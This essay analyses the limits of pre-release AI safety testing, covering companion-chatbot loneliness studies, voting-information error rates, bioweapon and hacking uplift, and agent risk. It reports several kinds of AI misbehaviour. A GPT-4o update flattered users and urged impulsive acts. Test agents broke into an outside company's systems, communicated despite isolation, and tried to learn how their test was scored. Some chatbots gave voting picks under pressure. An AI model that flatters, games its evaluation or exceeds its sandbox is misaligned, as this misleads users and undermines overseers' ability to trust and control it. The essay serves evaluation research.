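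A longer list of tests doesn't solve this. Covering 50 topics, six age groups, 20 languages and five conversation lengths, for example, would mean testing 30,000 combinations. To show that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful in each combination, a developer would need about 300 trials with no harmful answers, or 9 million conversations in total that someone has to grade. The list would still leave out any topic that nobody thought of.

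What a developer can learn before release therefore depends a great deal on the harm.

### Emotional harm and young users

Developers can't easily measure whether months of talking to a chatbot make people feel worse. They can test how the chatbot replies to someone who mentions suicide by writing thousands of such messages, placing some late in long conversations, and having clinicians grade the replies. But these tests don't show how months of use affect people. Records of real use don't easily show this either, because people who are already distressed may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

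Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 teenagers are seriously distressed. Half of the distressed teenagers use an AI companion (a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner), compared with a tenth of the others. In a given year, 20% of the distressed teenagers and 1% of the others have a crisis, whether or not they use a companion. The crisis rate is then 7.8% among users and 2.1% among everyone else. These figures make the companion look very dangerous, although it has no effect on crises. Differences in who uses companions could also hide a real benefit or exaggerate a real harm.

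*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion, and they were lonelier than the rest. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

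An experiment can separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met others in person more often. Their emotional state did not change significantly.

The evidence for an effect on loneliness is moderate. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the effect could be close to zero. Participants knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The study is also weak evidence about companion chatbots, since 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

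In that study, the effect was larger among people with older accounts, while the hours they spent on AI each day made no difference. If that is right, a two-week pre-release trial on new users could miss most of the effect.

Trials are even less practical for the worst outcomes. If one person in 10,000 would normally attempt suicide in a year and a chatbot doubles that rate, researchers would need to follow about 235,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An ethics committee is also unlikely to let them assign distressed children to a product they suspect is harmful.

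### Testing by stage of life

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose that outside evaluators organise their tests around the user's stage of life. They object that developers test for an imagined typical adult, and Kong observes the same of most safety benchmarks. In one of their examples, from 2021, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, a danger most adults would have recognised.

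The proposal divides life into six stages, from early childhood to the years after 65, and names five traits that affect how a system's behaviour turns into an injury:

- how well people understand what the system is and how it can be wrong
- how easily they can stop using it
- whether they are still learning, or trying to keep, a skill that they hand over to it
- how much damage they can do by acting on a wrong answer
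- how likely they are to replace human company with AI

Four of the five are more of a concern after age 65 than at any other stage of life. Older people may find it harder to judge what a system is, but they still control their savings and medical decisions. Williams and Scurrell point out that protective rules apply almost exclusively to children.

Each combination of a stage and a risk would get its own test, baseline and alarm threshold. For adolescents, evaluators might measure how long users take to end a conversation and how reliably the chatbot responds to a crisis. Simulated users would probe the system continuously, and specialists such as child psychologists would investigate anything suspicious. After release, evaluators would compare each age group with its own baseline, since a long session may mean something different for a 14-year-old than for a 40-year-old.

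This would make it obvious when nobody has tested a product for children or for people with dementia, but it wouldn't show that the tests are any good. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that researchers have not validated the five traits, and that it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of school, money and family. They leave it to others to set the thresholds.

The simulated users seem to be the weakest part of Williams and Scurrell's proposal. In the randomised study of medical chatbots by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients poorly predicted what real people did, and a nine-year-old simulated by a language model may be no better. Monitoring by age also requires a company to know how old its users are, but many children give a false age. Williams and Scurrell argue, probably correctly, that static checks of content before release can't detect harms that build up over months,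 so their proposal relies heavily on evidence from people already using the product.

### An update that users liked

Some emotional harms appear much sooner, but a developer can still miss them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it far too agreeable. According to the company's May 2025 account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

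The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new ratings weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests before release. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company trusted the good results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

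A larger user trial would have made the mistake worse. Flattery raises approval ratings, so OpenAI would have had a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. The testers had noticed the problem, but nobody had decided in advance how much concern from them should delay a launch.

This is a good argument for starting from a list of harms, because researchers had described sycophancy in language models years earlier and it is fairly easy to test for. An evaluator can describe a terrible business plan and see whether the model praises it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the quantitative results are good. But such a test doesn't measure how many people quit a job or stopped taking a medicine because ChatGPT encouraged them.

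### Wrong answers about voting

False information about voting should be easier to measure than emotional harm, because anyone can look up the right answer. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers test seven chatbots and AI search tools. They asked the tools questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), written by the nonprofit's founder.

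In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three voting answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. The tools failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

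McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic disputed them, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), gives both sides. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, which programmers use to connect Claude to their own software, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had checked internally and found the answers from the interface and the website comparable.

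The objection is reasonable in principle, because a company can add a good deal to a model on its own website. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from a partner organisation, which a test through a developer interface might miss. Either side could largely settle the dispute by putting the same questions to both versions on the same day and publishing the answers.

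The dispute over Claude accounts for only part of the overall error rate, which would fall from 13.9% to about 11% without Claude if each of the seven tools gave the same number of answers. Tests through the developer interface are also relevant to real use, because a local newspaper could build an election chatbot on that interface, and the chatbot's readers might not get the safeguards on Claude's website.

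Other tests in the same election season produced very different error rates. The organisation States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds (*AI and Elections*, 2026). Nix reported on another study in September (*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, 2026).

| Test | When | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | A factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
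| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | A factual error | 0% |
| Study reported by Nix | Reported September 2026 | Incomplete or outdated | Nearly a third |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

These rates can all be correct, because the tests used different questions, products and definitions. The 0% is the easiest to misread, because Google began replacing its written summaries with bare lists of links during the second round. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, which contain no sentence that could be false. Even if the other 323 answers were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 0.9%. States United notes that accurate answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

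A developer could run all of these tests before releasing a model, but the right answers change afterwards. Candidates withdraw and courts move deadlines, so a model that passes in June may give wrong answers in October even if it hasn't changed.

The number of people at risk also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one pre-election week were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. A test that copied the earlier mix of questions would have given elections about a tenth of the weight they had on Election Day, when voters had no time left to correct a mistake.

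A test that asks a chatbot a question only once can also miss how its answer changes later in the conversation. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York, and all five declined. After a few more messages, including one that said the user was "in a hurry", four supplied lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to get a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT this way.

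Anthropic found that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations in the same early week. That average may be a poor guide to the races where advice matters most, because people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding on judges and ballot measures, which they probably knew less about.

Estimating the harm also requires knowing how many people followed a wrong answer and what they would have found without AI. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One researcher quoted in the article argues for comparing AI with existing search tools, which were never perfect or neutral either. A chatbot that misleads 5.9% of voters does harm if a search engine would have misled 2% of them, and does some good if the search engine would have misled 10%.

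### Help for weapon-makers and hackers

In 2025, developers added safeguards because they "could not rule out" from their tests that their systems could help with biological weapons.

Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they test separate parts of the work, for example with exam questions, planning exercises or harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. If a model is useless at an essential part, they can conclude that it probably offers little help overall. They can't conclude this when a model does well on every part they can test, but they also haven't shown that it would help anyone complete the whole task. The developer then can't honestly claim that the model is dangerous or that it is safe.

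Small trials add to the uncertainty. Suppose 30 volunteers attempt a planning exercise with only the internet and three succeed, while six of another 30 succeed with a model's help. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.55 to 7.3. A developer that had decided a fivefold increase would be unacceptable couldn't rule one out from this trial. At the same success rates, it would need about 60 people in each group to do so. A larger trial still wouldn't show whether the exercise resembles a real attack, and a criminal group may be more patient and skilled than the volunteers.

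Safeguards are also difficult to assess, because the share of dangerous requests a filter blocks is a poor measure of how well it will stop a determined person. If a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, the company may ban the account long before then, or the attacker may discover a trick that works every time.

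If developers bear the burden of proof, some safeguards will restrict harmless models, and models will sometimes refuse to answer biologists' legitimate questions. Putting the burden on developers still seems sensible when so many people could die.

Hacking is easier to test, because evaluators can let a model attack a copy of a real program. Even so, the evidence was mixed for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

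Part of the reason may be that exploiting a flaw has an obvious result, since the attacker either gains control of the program or doesn't. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so evaluators can't calculate what share of them a model has found. Williams and Scurrell write that leading models showed in mid-2026 that they could identify large numbers of previously unknown flaws. To measure how much the new models added, someone would have to run older tools with the same budget, and then check which of the flaws found only by the new models an attacker could use. If a model finds 100 flaws and the older tools would have found 90 of them, the gain is ten.

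### Agents that cause harm during a test

A developer can run an agent in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the outside world, and count how often it takes an unauthorised action.

That count depends heavily on task length. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, it will take at least one harmful action in about 2% of 20-step tasks and 18% of 200-step tasks. Tests are often shorter than real work, so they can make an agent look much safer than it is. In real tasks, the steps are not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may repeat the same mistake until someone stops it.

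The damage also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If a chatbot invents an invoice, nobody is harmed until a person pays it, but an agent with access to the company's bank account can pay it immediately. Williams and Scurrell describe this as a transfer of authority from the user to the system, and call it the most urgent technical challenge for their proposal. The developer usually doesn't know which accounts and tools its customers will connect.

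In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into an outside company's systems. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

The harm occurred before deployment, so a framework that counts harms only from the release date would have missed it. Large test runs can themselves cause harm, so developers need to assess the risks before starting them. The incident also suggests that testing agents individually is not enough, since a group can do things that no member would have done alone.

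An agent tested without internet access can't attack a stranger's servers, but its evaluators learn less about how it would behave with access. A simulated internet is a reasonable compromise, although some models will recognise it as a test.

### Harms spread over millions of people

Some harms are too small to notice in one person and too widespread to attribute to one product. For example, people who let AI do their thinking may lose their judgement or never develop it, though Williams and Scurrell treat this as a hypothesis. Earlier studies covered adults who handed tasks over to technology, but not people still learning the skill, such as a junior lawyer who has never written a contract without help.

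Researchers could test part of this before release by having some students use an AI tutor for a term while others work without one, then giving everyone an exam without AI. That would measure one skill after a few months, but it wouldn't show whether the junior lawyer will be able to spot a bad contract ten years later, when the model will be long out of use. As non-users become scarce, researchers may have to take AI away from existing users instead, as Zhao and colleagues did.

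Small effects can matter when a product has many users. Suppose ordinary AI use raises every user's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, the amount by which two weeks without AI lowered loneliness in the experiment. If loneliness follows a normal distribution, the share of users more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 6,000 more very lonely people per million users. None of them could show that AI was the cause. A trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect the difference reliably with a single survey.

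Job losses are easier to count than declines in people's judgement, but testing the model can't predict them. Suppose tests show that an agent can handle 40% of the calls at a centre with 100 staff. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs 60 people. If cheaper service leads customers to call 50% more often, it needs 90. Or the employer might keep all 100 and answer calls faster.

It is hard to tell how many job losses AI caused, even after they have happened. A recession or employers moving work to a cheaper country can reduce employment in the same year, and several companies' models may be doing the work. A regulator could set a limit on job losses in an industry, but it couldn't easily turn that limit into a condition for releasing one model, because employers could buy a similar model from another company.
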